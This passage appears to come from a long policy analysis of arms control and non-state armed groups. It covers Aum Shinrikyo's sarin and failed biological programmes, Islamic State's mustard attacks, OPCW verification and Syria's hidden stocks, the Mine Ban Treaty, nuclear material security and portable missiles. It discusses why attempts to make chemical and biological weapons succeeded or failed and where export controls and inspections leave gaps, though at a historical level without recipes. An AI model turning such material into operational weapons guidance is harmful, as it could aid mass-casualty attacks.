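Aum began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio run by Chizuo Matsumoto, who later called himself Shoko Asahara. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Asahara had long predicted an apocalypse. After the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes, he seems to have decided to bring it about. Roughly a dozen members of his inner circle carried out the attacks. Ordinary followers staffed the production buildings, probably often without knowing what they were making.

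The cult tried biological weapons first. Members feared that an order from a culture collection would lead the police to them, so they looked for botulinum bacteria in the soil. They later obtained anthrax from a sympathiser, but it was a vaccine strain, which does not cause the disease. Danzig and colleagues estimate from members' accounts that the cult produced 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin. In 1990 it sprayed large amounts from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, not even a member who had slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned. In 1993 members sprayed their anthrax from the roof of a cult building in a residential district. Neighbours complained of the smell, and the police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack.

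The gas was more dangerous. Two members, Masami Tsuchiya and Seiichi Endo, had made sarin by 1993, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. The main production building, supposedly a shrine to the Hindu god Shiva, contained first-rate equipment bought from suppliers. In June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people at the time. On 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (1999). The injury count includes many people who went to hospital frightened but showed no signs of poisoning. A fourteenth victim died in 2020.

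The cult also made small amounts of other agents for assassination attempts. Bleek writes that these all failed, but Japanese courts convicted members of killing a man in Osaka with the nerve agent VX in December 1994.

### Why the gas worked and the germs did not

When Danzig presented the first edition of the study, he explained that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas in chemistry "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Growing bacteria therefore depends more on tacit knowledge than chemistry does. Endo, who ran the biological work, had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, and had little practical experience of bacteria, while Tsuchiya, who worked on the chemical side, was a trained chemist.

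Poor management made matters worse. When mice showed no effect from the botulinum liquid, the cult sprayed it over Tokyo anyway. Its leaders chased one scheme after another, including earthquake machines and a search for uranium in Australia. Bleek concludes that bungling had as much to do with the biological failure as the difficulty of the task, so a more patient group might get further. Asahara had another theory. He decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. (Zawahiri, reading similar warnings a few years later, believed them.)

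Aum's chemical programme only partly succeeded. After years of work and millions of dollars, the cult killed fewer people in Tokyo than a large car bomb can. But it had made that batch of sarin in a hurry because it expected a police raid, and the product was impure. With another month, the same chemists might have killed many more people, so the death toll is a poor measure of what Aum could do.

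Around the time of Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Tokyo, several senior American figures predicted that terrorists would carry out a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). In the three decades since Tokyo, no chemical attack by a non-state group is known to have killed as many people by poisoning.

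### Islamic State's programme in Mosul

Iraqi jihadists experimented with poisons for years before Islamic State existed. Its forerunner, al-Qaeda in Iraq, carried out about twenty attacks with chlorine-laden vehicle bombs between October 2006 and June 2007. The chlorine killed no more people than the explosives alone would have. Columb Strack, an analyst at the defence publisher Jane's, traces this history in the Combating Terrorism Center's *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* (2017) and attributes the end of the campaign to the arrest of a leading member. Markus Binder, Jillian Quigley and Herbert Tinsley, of the University of Maryland, suggest in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Islamic State Chemical Weapons* (2018) that the attackers may have run out of chlorine, because Iraq's government seems to have suspended shipments. If so, the suspension did the public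 serious harm, because waterworks also needed the chlorine and a cholera epidemic infected 7,000 people in 2007.

The group gained far better facilities when it captured Mosul in June 2014. A United Nations team, UNITAD, later gathered evidence of its crimes for prosecutions. According to UNITAD's *ISIL (Da'esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq*, the group took over the University of Mosul's laboratories, equipment and chemical stores and put its own scientists to work there. They developed at least eight toxic substances, tested some of them on prisoners, and turned two into usable weapons. The list includes substances as ordinary as chlorine and nicotine. The important product was sulphur mustard, a blistering agent that armies used in the First World War. The group put chemicals into rockets, mortar bombs and roadside bombs.

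Strack thinks that secure territory, laboratory equipment and easy access to chemicals made the programme possible. The group held a sulphur mine, water-treatment works and fertiliser plants, so it hardly needed to import anything. Hart, in *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Iraq*, notes that investigators who traced its foreign purchases found ingredients for explosives but none specific to standard chemical warfare agents. Export controls could therefore block little of what the programme used.

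Holding territory let Islamic State produce mustard in quantity and fire it across a front line, but it did not make up for the group's shortage of skill. Mustard is a cruder poison than the nerve agents, several of which Aum made without holding any territory. Some Islamic State members had reportedly worked in Saddam Hussein's chemical programme in the 1980s, but Strack doubts that they had been senior, because the group's mustard was of low quality and no public evidence shows that it ever made a nerve agent.

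### How many people it hurt, and how it ended

The counts of its attacks differ widely.

| Count | Area | Attacks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strack | Iraq and Syria | 76 | Local news and social media, much of it unverified |
| Binder and colleagues | Iraq and Syria | about 37 | Three sets of incident data, after discarding disproved and retracted reports |
| UNITAD | Iraq only | 1 established, at least 12 more possible | Witnesses, medical records, documents and site visits |

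IHS Markit's *Islamic State chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria* (2017) contains the data behind the highest count. It attributes 28 attacks to chlorine and 17 to mustard, and does not specify the chemical in the other 31. UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use* reported the UN figure as "at least 13 attacks", although UNITAD's own summary says only that the group may have carried out twelve of them.

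The case UNITAD has established is Islamic State's shelling of Taza Khurmatu, a mainly Shia Turkmen town, on 8 March 2016. At least 27 of the rockets contained mustard. Two children died, and thousands of residents sought treatment. For other mustard attacks, Binder and colleagues found good support for only one death, also of a child, and 39 injuries. By December 2021 UNITAD had identified more than 3,000 victims of the group's chemical attacks, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), but investigators can still confirm very few deaths.

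Islamic State killed far more people by conventional means than with chemical weapons. Strack judged its chemical shells no deadlier than conventional ones. UNITAD thinks Iraqi authorities may have stopped four attempted chemical attacks in Baghdad between June and August 2016. That July, a conventional truck bomb killed more than 300 people in the city's Karrada district.

The gas was more useful for slowing an advance and for frightening people, who remembered Saddam's use of it. Oddly, the group never boasted about it. Binder and colleagues checked more than 80 issues of its magazines and newspaper and found no mention of chemical weapons in those published within a week of 16 chemical incidents. They suspected that the leaders were unenthusiastic about the programme. UNITAD has since found that the highest leadership authorised the attacks and paid fighters rewards for carrying them out,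 so the silence probably had some other cause, perhaps fear of disgusting supporters.

Conventional force and good intelligence ended the programme. In February 2016 American special forces captured Suleiman Daoud al-Bakkar, one of its leading figures, and his interrogation led directly to air strikes on laboratories and stores. Iraqi troops then cut Mosul off, and Strack found no chemical attack in the months after the group lost the city in mid-2017. By then the group could harass troops more cheaply with small drones. Knowledge of how to make the weapons spread further than the weapons themselves. In July 2017 Australian police arrested two brothers in Sydney. A member in Syria had been coaching them to build a device for releasing toxic gas, but they were nowhere near a working one.

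### What the Convention removed and what it controls

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections that the biological treaty lacks. In July 2023 it verified the destruction of the last declared stocks, held by the United States, which brought the total destroyed since 1997 to 72,304 tonnes (OPCW, 2023). Eight states had declared weapons, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Milestone along the way to disarmament* (2023).

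The dismantling of Iraq's Muthanna plant kept usable nerve agents from Islamic State, which could not make its own. Muthanna was once Saddam Hussein's largest chemical weapons plant. UN inspectors dismantled it in the 1990s, leaving two sealed bunkers, one of which held 2,500 sarin rockets too badly damaged for anyone to remove safely. Islamic State captured the site in July 2014. Iraqi forces recovered it later that year, and a deputy foreign minister said the group had not broken into either bunker. Laboratory tests on mustard agent from a 2015 attack in Syria also pointed to a different production process from Saddam's.

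The credit here belongs to the inspectors the UN sent after the 1991 Gulf War, long before Iraq joined the Convention. They did not find everything. In 2005 and 2006, the CIA reportedly bought 400 old chemical munitions in Iraq that had reached the black market.

State stockpiles do not necessarily reach non-state actors. There is no good evidence that Aum bought any chemical shells, although it had an office in Russia and bought rifles and a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. At the time, Russia held about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and its guards often went unpaid.

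The Convention also covers civilian industry. It sorts dangerous chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) into three schedules by how useful they are for weapons and how widely industry needs them. Members must declare plants that handle more than certain amounts of them, accept inspections and restrict exports. In 2025 the OPCW inspected 200 sites in 39 countries. It planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its director-general, Fernando Arias, warned in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that travel costs and insecurity might prevent it from completing the 2026 programme.

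These inspections are designed to catch governments. Inspectors visit declared factories, so they would not have visited the building Aum disguised as a shrine. A similar group today would be more likely to encounter a supplier that asks what an order is for, but such checks depend on national laws that many member states have not fully enacted. The controls are also much tighter for the ingredients of nerve agents than for chlorine, which no treaty could ban because modern cities need it. Where insurgents hold the factory, the controls do not work at all.

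### Syria's violations

Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. The OPCW had removed the last of the declared chemicals from the country by June 2014, the month Islamic State took Mosul.

Assad had kept some of his chemical weapons, and his forces went on using gas. The OPCW has since attributed several attacks to them, including one in October 2016 in which a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita and injured 35 people. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025), Arias said that documents and interviews gathered after Assad's fall confirmed a sustained effort to mislead the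 inspectors. More than 100 further sites may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme.

As with the Soviet germ programme, the most important cheat was a government, and its cheating may also have encouraged Islamic State. Binder and colleagues think the Syrian army's frequent use of gas from 2012 onwards probably drew the group's attention to chemical weapons, and to industrial chemicals that anyone could buy.

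In December 2024 an insurgent coalition overthrew Assad, and a non-state group in effect inherited whatever chemical weapons the state had hidden. Fortunately, this group wanted international recognition more than it wanted the weapons. The new president, the former insurgent commander Ahmed al-Sharaa, opened sites to inspectors, who found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria regained its vote in July 2026, as Newsday (2026) reported. By September the authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In November a Syrian minister announced the destruction of the first chemical missile, according to Attal's *Al-Saleh* (2026), a report for the state news agency.

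Even so, undeclared weapons are very easy to lose, and some of the arsenal may have gone missing. In January 2026 OPCW inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and found them gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day they said a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them after their removal in December. At the scrapyard, the inspectors saw parts that may have come from gas cylinders, and the official account may well be true.

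### Whether a stockpile would have helped against either group

In 1995 the United States, Japan's ally, still held more than 25,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, but this stockpile did nothing to deter Aum. Asahara wanted a catastrophe that only his followers would survive, though he did fear arrest. When police detained three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the cult assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not resume its biological work until 1992.

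The United States and Russia both still had chemical weapons while Islamic State was using its own. Gas would have been a terrible weapon against the fighters in Mosul, because they lived among the people the coalition was trying to free. The coalition also didn't need gas to destroy a laboratory, since air strikes could do that.

One reported incident counts in favour of keeping a stockpile. In April 2016 Islamic State attacked Sayqal air base, north-east of Damascus, and a senior Israeli official, whom the *Telegraph* did not name, said Syrian forces used sarin to avoid being overrun. If this is true, a banned weapon helped a government hold off Islamic State. But a Syrian defector had said the year before that the government was storing chemical weapons at the base, so the garrison may have used some of them to keep the rest from being captured. Losing the base would have been far less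 dangerous if no chemical weapons had been stored there.

Defence against gas, like defence against germs, does not require a stock of weapons. The Tokyo police wore protective suits from the military when they raided Aum's buildings after the subway attack. Members of the Convention can ask one another for protective equipment and training. The OPCW has given Ukraine 90 sets of detection equipment and trained its emergency workers. Each member may keep up to a tonne of the most dangerous agents for research, medicine and protection, which is ample for testing masks and antidotes.

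## Antipersonnel mines under the 1997 ban

An antipersonnel mine is a device that explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes near it. Making one takes far less skill than making sarin, and insurgents with a workshop and a supply of explosive can produce them in large numbers. Most governments have given up mines, but armed groups still build and lay their own. The objection to restraint therefore applies better to mines than to biological or chemical weapons.

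### What the treaty forbids and what its members did

The Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, opened for signature in December 1997 and came into force in March 1999. Its members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines under any circumstances. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten years to clear the minefields on their territory, though they may keep a small number of mines for training deminers. Whether the treaty bans a device depends on how it is set off. The ban does not cover mines that only a vehicle would set off or charges that a soldier fires by command, but it does cover improvised mines, which are home-made bombs that the victim sets off.

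The treaty has no inspectors. The closest substitute is a yearly survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition of charities that campaigned for the ban. The latest edition available in full is *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Its researchers work from government declarations, press reports, databases of violent incidents and local contacts. The campaign wants the treaty to succeed, but the survey includes many findings that embarrass the treaty's members.

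By the campaign's count, 94 members have together destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. The campaign still lists twelve as producers, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be active. It also estimates that countries outside the treaty held about 160 million mines in 1999 and may now hold fewer than 50 million. Most of that fall may reflect an earlier overestimate of China's stock, which the campaign once put at 110 million. China told the campaign in 2014 that the true number was below five million.

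The legal trade largely ended in the mid-1990s, before the treaty came into force. The United States had stopped exporting mines in 1992. From 1999 until late 2024, the campaign found no conclusive evidence of one state supplying mines to another, although deminers in Afghanistan found hundreds of Iranian mines stamped 1999 and 2000. In November and December 2024, the United States announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine.

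The end of the trade affected armed groups as well as armies. Rebels in Angola and Cambodia had laid factory-made mines that foreign governments gave them. A group without such a sponsor has to make its own mines or take them from someone else.

### Where armed groups still lay mines

Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that armed groups laid antipersonnel mines in 13 countries between mid-2024 and October 2025. Ten of them, Colombia and nine African states mostly in or near the Sahel, belong to the treaty. The other three are India, Myanmar and Pakistan. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the same 13 appear in the 2026 survey.

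Colombia keeps the best records of mine use. Its government logged 1,007 incidents in 2024, 13 per cent more than the year before. It attributed 708 to dissidents from the FARC, the guerrilla army that made peace in 2016, and 164 to the National Liberation Army, another guerrilla group. The guerrillas ignore the treaty that binds the Colombian army, which is the situation critics of arms control describe.

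In Burkina Faso the weapon spread for a different reason. Armed groups there used to set off roadside bombs by remote signal, which let them choose the target. When the authorities began to block the signals, the groups switched to pressure plates, which need no signal and can be set off by anyone who comes along. They have used them since 2018, and improvised mines and other home-made bombs have since caused more than 1,600 casualties in the country. In neighbouring Togo in September 2025, a device that observers blamed on the jihadist coalition JNIM killed all five members of a refugee family travelling by donkey cart.

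Myanmar's rebels also capture mines from the army, which has laid them every year since the campaign began its survey in 1999. Between January 2022 and September 2025, the army's opponents captured mines from it on more than 60 occasions. Myanmar never joined the treaty, so these mines came from a state that had not given them up.

### What the casualty figures show

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines counts people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells and grenades. It separates factory-made antipersonnel mines from improvised ones. The totals in the table also include vehicle mines, explosive remnants and unidentified devices.

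| Year | Factory-made antipersonnel mines | Improvised mines | All mines and explosive remnants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 439 | 2,126 | 7,093 |
| 2021 | 414 | 1,741 | 5,544 |
| 2022 | 628 | 1,517 | 4,709 |
| 2023 | 833 | 2,071 | 5,757 |
| 2024 | 1,540 | 2,077 | 6,279 |

The 2025 total was 6,929, the highest since 2020.

Improvised mines caused more casualties than factory-made ones in each of these years, which supports the objection. But casualties from improvised mines were slightly lower in 2024 than in 2020, while those from factory-made mines more than tripled, to their highest level since 2011. If armed groups had been steadily exploiting a weapon that states had abandoned, the growth should have been in casualties from improvised mines.

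Myanmar probably accounts for much of the increase. Mizzima Business Weekly's *Myanmar Records World's Highest Landmine Casualties as Conflict Intensifies, Says Landmine Monitor* (2026) attributes two-thirds of the country's 2,029 casualties in 2024 to antipersonnel mines. If the campaign classed all of those mines as factory-made, Myanmar accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the world's casualties in that column. Both sides in Myanmar make and lay mines, so the column does not measure the conduct of states alone, but it mainly reflects a war in a country whose army never accepted the ban. Landmine Monitor (2025) likewise attributed the global rise in 2024 largely to countries at war, particularly those outside the treaty.

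Syria accounts for much of the rise in 2025. Its casualties went up by more than half, to 1,602, as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the global total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. In Syria, though, explosives left over from the war caused many of the casualties.

Comparisons with earlier decades are rougher. In the 1990s campaigners often quoted a figure of around 26,000 casualties a year, which was probably a loose estimate. The survey counted about 25 casualties a day in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013, close to the lowest point. The 2025 figure is equivalent to 19 a day. Casualties have roughly doubled since the low but remain below their level when the treaty began. The treaty accounts for only part of the earlier fall, since several heavily mined countries also stopped fighting. Clearance helped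 too, and deminers destroyed another 115,000 antipersonnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

All of these counts are too low, by amounts that vary between countries and years. In June 2026, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) listed 745 casualties in Myanmar for the previous year. By November the figure was 1,891. The campaign's 2024 totals for Ukraine and Yemen are within a few per cent of those from separate monitoring projects, but the campaign takes this as a sign that everyone is missing the same people. A rise in recorded casualties may also partly reflect better counting. The category "improvised mine" is broad because investigators can rarely tell after an explosion whether a person's weight would have been enough to set off the device.

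### Whether armed groups gained from the ban

Armed groups kept antipersonnel mines after most states gave them up, but this does not establish whether the groups are better off because of the states' decision.

Mines are useful to non-state actors. Meselson's point that gas would favour guerrillas over government troops applies even better to mines, because an army has to supply its posts and patrol predictable routes, and a few mines in the road can slow both. However, civilians made up 86 per cent of recorded casualties in 2024, and soldiers, police and fighters about 9 per cent, though armies often do not disclose their losses.

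A government's own minefields would do little against mines laid by non-state groups, because a mine cannot find or disarm another mine. Detectors, armoured vehicles, trained deminers and information from local people protect patrols, and the treaty permits all of these. It also lets members keep live mines for training, and 62 do.

A government could still use mines to guard a base, a pipeline or a border against infiltrators, as Myanmar's army does. In 2019 a defence official told the campaign that soldiers lay mines around their positions when their numbers are small, and around infrastructure such as microwave towers. This is the strongest argument that the ban deprives governments of a defence against insurgents, because mines would give a garrison with too few soldiers a cheap substitute for sentries.

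Myanmar's experience is still discouraging. Opponents of its military have overrun many army posts and taken mines from them. In May 2024 one of these groups, the Arakan Army, captured the border with Bangladesh, opened paths through the minefields there and began charging people to cross. A Rohingya woman told the campaign that she and her brother had paid about nine dollars for a pass and a guide. Lieutenant General Leonīds Kalniņš, then commander of Latvia's armed forces, said in 2024 that somebody has to watch a minefield day and night, which is a general reason to doubt that mines save labour. If an army can't spare people to watch its minefields, its enemy may take the mines and use them.

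India and Pakistan also kept their mines, an estimated four to five million in India and six million in Pakistan, but armed groups still lay mines inside both countries. A Pakistani partner of the campaign counted five antipersonnel mine incidents in 2022, 22 in 2023 and 43 in 2024. Three countries are too few to prove anything, and India and Pakistan hold their mines mainly for use against each other. But there is no sign that keeping mines gave the three countries any protection that Colombia or Mali gave up by joining the ban.

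The first two premises of the objection therefore hold for mines. Armed groups do not comply, and they do not need help from the states that abstain. The third premise, that those states lose a defence by abstaining, mostly fails. In the earlier test, *q* is high but *f* is close to zero, so *D* stays small however many mines the groups lay.

The gain on the other side, *L*, is real but hard to estimate. Groups in the Sahel build their mines one at a time, which suggests that they cannot get factory-made ones in bulk. The 55 million mines that states destroyed would have been an obvious source, through theft or sponsors. But improvised mines replace some of those that such groups would otherwise have stolen or bought, so the ban has spared fewer people than the number of destroyed mines suggests.

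### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined at around the same time, and the treaty now has 162 members.

None of the five withdrawing states gave armed groups as a reason. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended withdrawal because the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown. They wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending the alliance's eastern flank. Finland's prime minister said his country faced no immediate military threat but should be able to prepare for changes in a more versatile way. These reasons concern rival states, so the withdrawals do not prove that restraint gives insurgents an advantage.

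Military officials in some of these countries had recently seen no need to leave the treaty. Kalniņš said that mines were a small reinforcing part of a barrier and ineffective against mechanised infantry, and that Latvia had better weapons for the purpose. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that his country could meet its military objectives without withdrawing. The Finnish Defence Forces wrote in 2022 that they did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical and necessary capability. These assessments may have underestimated mines, since Russian minefields did much to stall Ukraine's 2023 counter-offensive, but they suggest that the change in policy was at least as much political as technical.

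The new stocks could be large. The charity Action on Armed Violence criticised one of the plans in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades of humanitarian progress* (Overton, 2026). Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated that they will make mines again. Terrorists are unlikely to get mines from a well-guarded depot in Finland, but each new producer could also export them, and the loss of nearly all exporters was the effect of the ban that most limited armed groups.

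Ukraine could not withdraw, because the treaty does not let a member do so while it is fighting a war. In July 2025 it instead notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation until the war with Russia ends. The Ukrainian bill behind the decision relies on a rule of treaty law about fundamental changes of circumstances, on the grounds that Ukraine joined because of the security assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States gave it in 1994. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines answers that the treaty has no provision for suspension, that it was meant to apply in wartime, and that Ukraine knew this when it signed. The legal argument against Ukraine is strong, but it is easier to make from outside a country that Russia, which never joined the treaty, has mined on a vast scale.

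Ukraine had already loosened its restraint. It never destroyed some 3.4 million old mines that it should have disposed of by 2010, and it accepted American mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) notes that Ukraine was still investigating reports that its forces used mines around the city of Izium in 2022. Ukrainian volunteers have also raised money online to 3D-print 10,000 small mines for drones to drop, although the government denied in its official declaration for 2024 that Ukraine produces any. Insurgents elsewhere can buy the same printers that these volunteers use.

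### Armed groups that renounce mines

Only states can join the Mine Ban Treaty. Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation founded in 2000, offers armed groups a parallel document, the Deed of Commitment. A group that signs it accepts a total ban on antipersonnel mines, including improvised ones, promises to cooperate in clearing them and agrees to let Geneva Call check that it complies.

At least 70 armed groups have promised to stop using mines since 1997, 48 of them by signing the Deed. Most of the others made their own declarations, and two gave up mines in peace agreements in Colombia and Nepal. The exact number is uncertain because groups split, disappear or become part of a government. No group made a new promise between January 2024 and October 2025.

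The large number of groups that have signed the Deed is evidence against the idea that people outside the law never accept limits. A group that hopes to govern, or to negotiate with foreign diplomats, has reasons to look respectable, and its own supporters farm the land it mines. Groups such as JNIM have less use for foreign approval. So the Deed probably attracts the groups that are easiest to persuade, and some of them might have stopped using mines without it.

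The tally counts promises, and there is much less evidence about how well groups keep them. Two cases outside the Deed suggest that a promise lasts about as long as the political agreement behind it. The FARC gave up mines when it made peace, but fighters who rejected the agreement were responsible for most of the mine incidents that Colombia recorded in 2024. In Myanmar, eight ethnic armed groups, including the Karen National Union, agreed in a 2015 ceasefire with the government to stop planting mines. The commitment appears to have lapsed after the military coup of 2021, and in January 2025 the union's armed wing mined a road in Kayin state. It had warned the villagers by word of mouth, but one of the mines killed a Buddhist monk.

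## Weapons that came from state stocks: nuclear material, portable missiles and hacking tools

Insurgents can build a mine in a workshop, so a state that gives up mines does not take them away from its enemies. Groups cannot make some other weapons themselves and have to get them from a government. Joy's argument that a country pursuing biological weapons creates a threat to itself should apply best to weapons of this kind. The anthrax in the letters of 2001 probably came from a single flask in an army laboratory. Governments hold far larger stocks of nuclear material, portable missiles and secret software flaws, and they have lost control of some of each.

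### Nuclear material

A nuclear bomb needs material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The most common kinds are highly enriched uranium and plutonium (Friess, Kütt and colleagues, *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*), and both are extremely hard to make. Fewer than one in a hundred atoms of natural uranium are the useful type, uranium-235. These atoms are chemically identical to the rest and only about 1 per cent lighter, so separating them takes a large industrial plant. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and extracting it takes a heavily shielded chemical works. Iraq spent about a decade and billions of dollars on enrichment before the 1991 Gulf War and never made enough for a bomb. Aum Shinrikyo sought uranium ore in Australia, but the ore would have been useless to it without an enrichment plant.

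No terrorist group has produced either material, so controlling state stocks and the civil plants that states license can limit terrorists' access to both. The figures below are estimates, in tonnes, for the start of 2025. They come from *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts.

| | Highly enriched uranium | Separated plutonium |
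|---|---|---|
| In weapons or available for them | 1,100 | 140 |
| Not available for weapons | 140 | 430 |
| Total | 1,240 | 570 |

A first bomb would take kilograms or tens of kilograms, so a thief would need only a tiny fraction of these totals. International safeguards, which check a country's accounts but don't physically guard the material, cover only about eight tonnes of the uranium. Much of the plutonium never belonged to a weapons programme. Britain has about three tonnes in or available for warheads, but it stores 140.9 tonnes of civil plutonium, some of it Japanese, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). A country could give up its nuclear weapons and still have most of the material a thief might want, although civil plutonium is harder to use in a weapon.

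The UN's nuclear watchdog, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), keeps a database of radioactive material that has gone missing or turned up where it should not be. Governments reported 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025, and 359 of them probably involved trafficking or malicious use, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Only about 14 per cent of the incidents involved nuclear material. Most involved other radioactive material, such as the sources used in hospitals and factories, which could contaminate a street but can't cause a nuclear explosion.

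Nuclear Engineering International reported that the database includes 730 thefts and attempted thefts, almost 55 per cent of them during transport. The material is still missing in 59 per cent of the transport cases, or a little under 240.

Police and customs officers have seized highly enriched uranium or plutonium only about twenty times, usually in gram quantities. The two largest seizures, in St Petersburg and Prague in 1994, were roughly three kilograms each. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a little at a time, and the plant did not notice. Police caught him by accident at a railway station because he was with neighbours they suspected of stealing batteries.

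Nobody has documented a sale of such material to a terrorist group, and in several cases the only willing buyer was an undercover officer. But the record covers only people who were caught. Staff at a plant may not notice that uranium is missing, as they did not at Smirnov's, and so never report the theft.

Much of the seized material seems to have come from the former Soviet Union, and the largest effort to secure nuclear stocks took place there. In 1991 the US Congress passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that paid for fences, detectors, better accounting and the dismantling of weapons. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent the warheads they inherited back to Russia by the end of 1996. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly guarded factory in Kazakhstan, with the government's consent. Under a separate deal,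 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of uranium from weapons and sold it as reactor fuel, which supplied about a tenth of American electricity for much of the two decades to 2013.

Neither country lost a defence against terrorists by doing this, since a nuclear arsenal does not help find smugglers and both kept thousands of warheads anyway. In the earlier test, *q*, the chance that a group succeeds by some other route, is close to zero, so nearly all of the risk lies in *p* and in the stocks of other countries. A thief who cannot get into one site may try another, so the worst-guarded building can matter more than the total tonnage. For this reason, later programmes removed small amounts of bomb-usable fuel from research reactors, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires all states to secure such material.

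IPFM says the American and Russian effort to eliminate surplus material has stalled. Russia suspended its part in a plutonium disposal agreement in 2016 and formally left it in October 2025. The United States stopped diluting surplus plutonium for disposal in May 2025 and offered it to industry instead. Private reactors may eventually use it up, but until then more plutonium could travel to more places. India and Pakistan are still producing material for weapons, and Israel probably is too.

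### Shoulder-fired missiles

A shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile weighs 15 to 19 kilograms with its launcher, fits in the back of a car and can hit an aircraft about 4,500 metres up. *Acquisition and Use of MANPADS Against Commercial Aviation*, a RAND study by Zeigler, Hou and colleagues for the US State Department, reports that as many as twenty countries have learned to make them. These countries have produced about a million, of which perhaps 750,000 remain. Armed groups have repaired and adapted such missiles, but building a heat-seeking one requires an arms industry.

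Wealth alone does not seem to be enough for a group to get portable missiles. Schroeder's *Arsenal Upgrades* (2026), written for the Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva, found that most groups that have them either receive military aid from a government or have overrun a government depot. Outside the Middle East and North Africa, few other groups have acquired them, even among wealthy drug cartels.

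During the Cold War, governments gave away portable missiles. The United States supplied Afghan fighters with about 900 Stingers, according to RANE's *Man-Portable Air Defense Systems* (2010), though other accounts put the number above 2,000. It also armed UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola. The Soviet Union supported the Zimbabwean guerrillas who shot down an Air Rhodesia airliner in 1978. After Soviet troops left Afghanistan, the CIA spent tens of millions of dollars trying to buy back unused Stingers.

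Zeigler and colleagues counted 65 attacks on civil aircraft between 1973 and 2007, which killed more than 1,000 people in total. They attribute 22 of these to UNITA. Only two of the 22 are known to have involved a Stinger, and the model used in the others is uncertain, so the attacks cannot all be attributed to the missiles the United States gave UNITA. Jet airliners survived more often than smaller aircraft. Seven of 17 attacks on jets caused a crash, compared with 34 of 41 attacks on propeller planes.

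Libya became the largest source of looted missiles in 2011. Zeigler and colleagues put its stock at roughly 21,000. That figure probably reflects what Muammar Gaddafi had bought, since nobody has counted what survived the civil war. Rebels and looters emptied many of his depots. Some missiles may have reached insurgents in Mali, according to the Arms Control Association's *MANPADS at a Glance*, and al-Qaeda instructions for using such weapons surfaced there during the French intervention in 2013.

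The looters might have found nuclear weapons equipment and highly enriched uranium if these had not already left Libya. Gaddafi gave up a secret nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and American aircraft flew out its most sensitive equipment. The last highly enriched uranium from Libya's research reactor went to Russia in December 2009, fourteen months before the uprising. Thousands of barrels of unenriched uranium stayed behind. About 2.5 tonnes of it went missing in 2023, but the loss was more embarrassing than dangerous, because only someone with an enrichment plant could have made a bomb from it.

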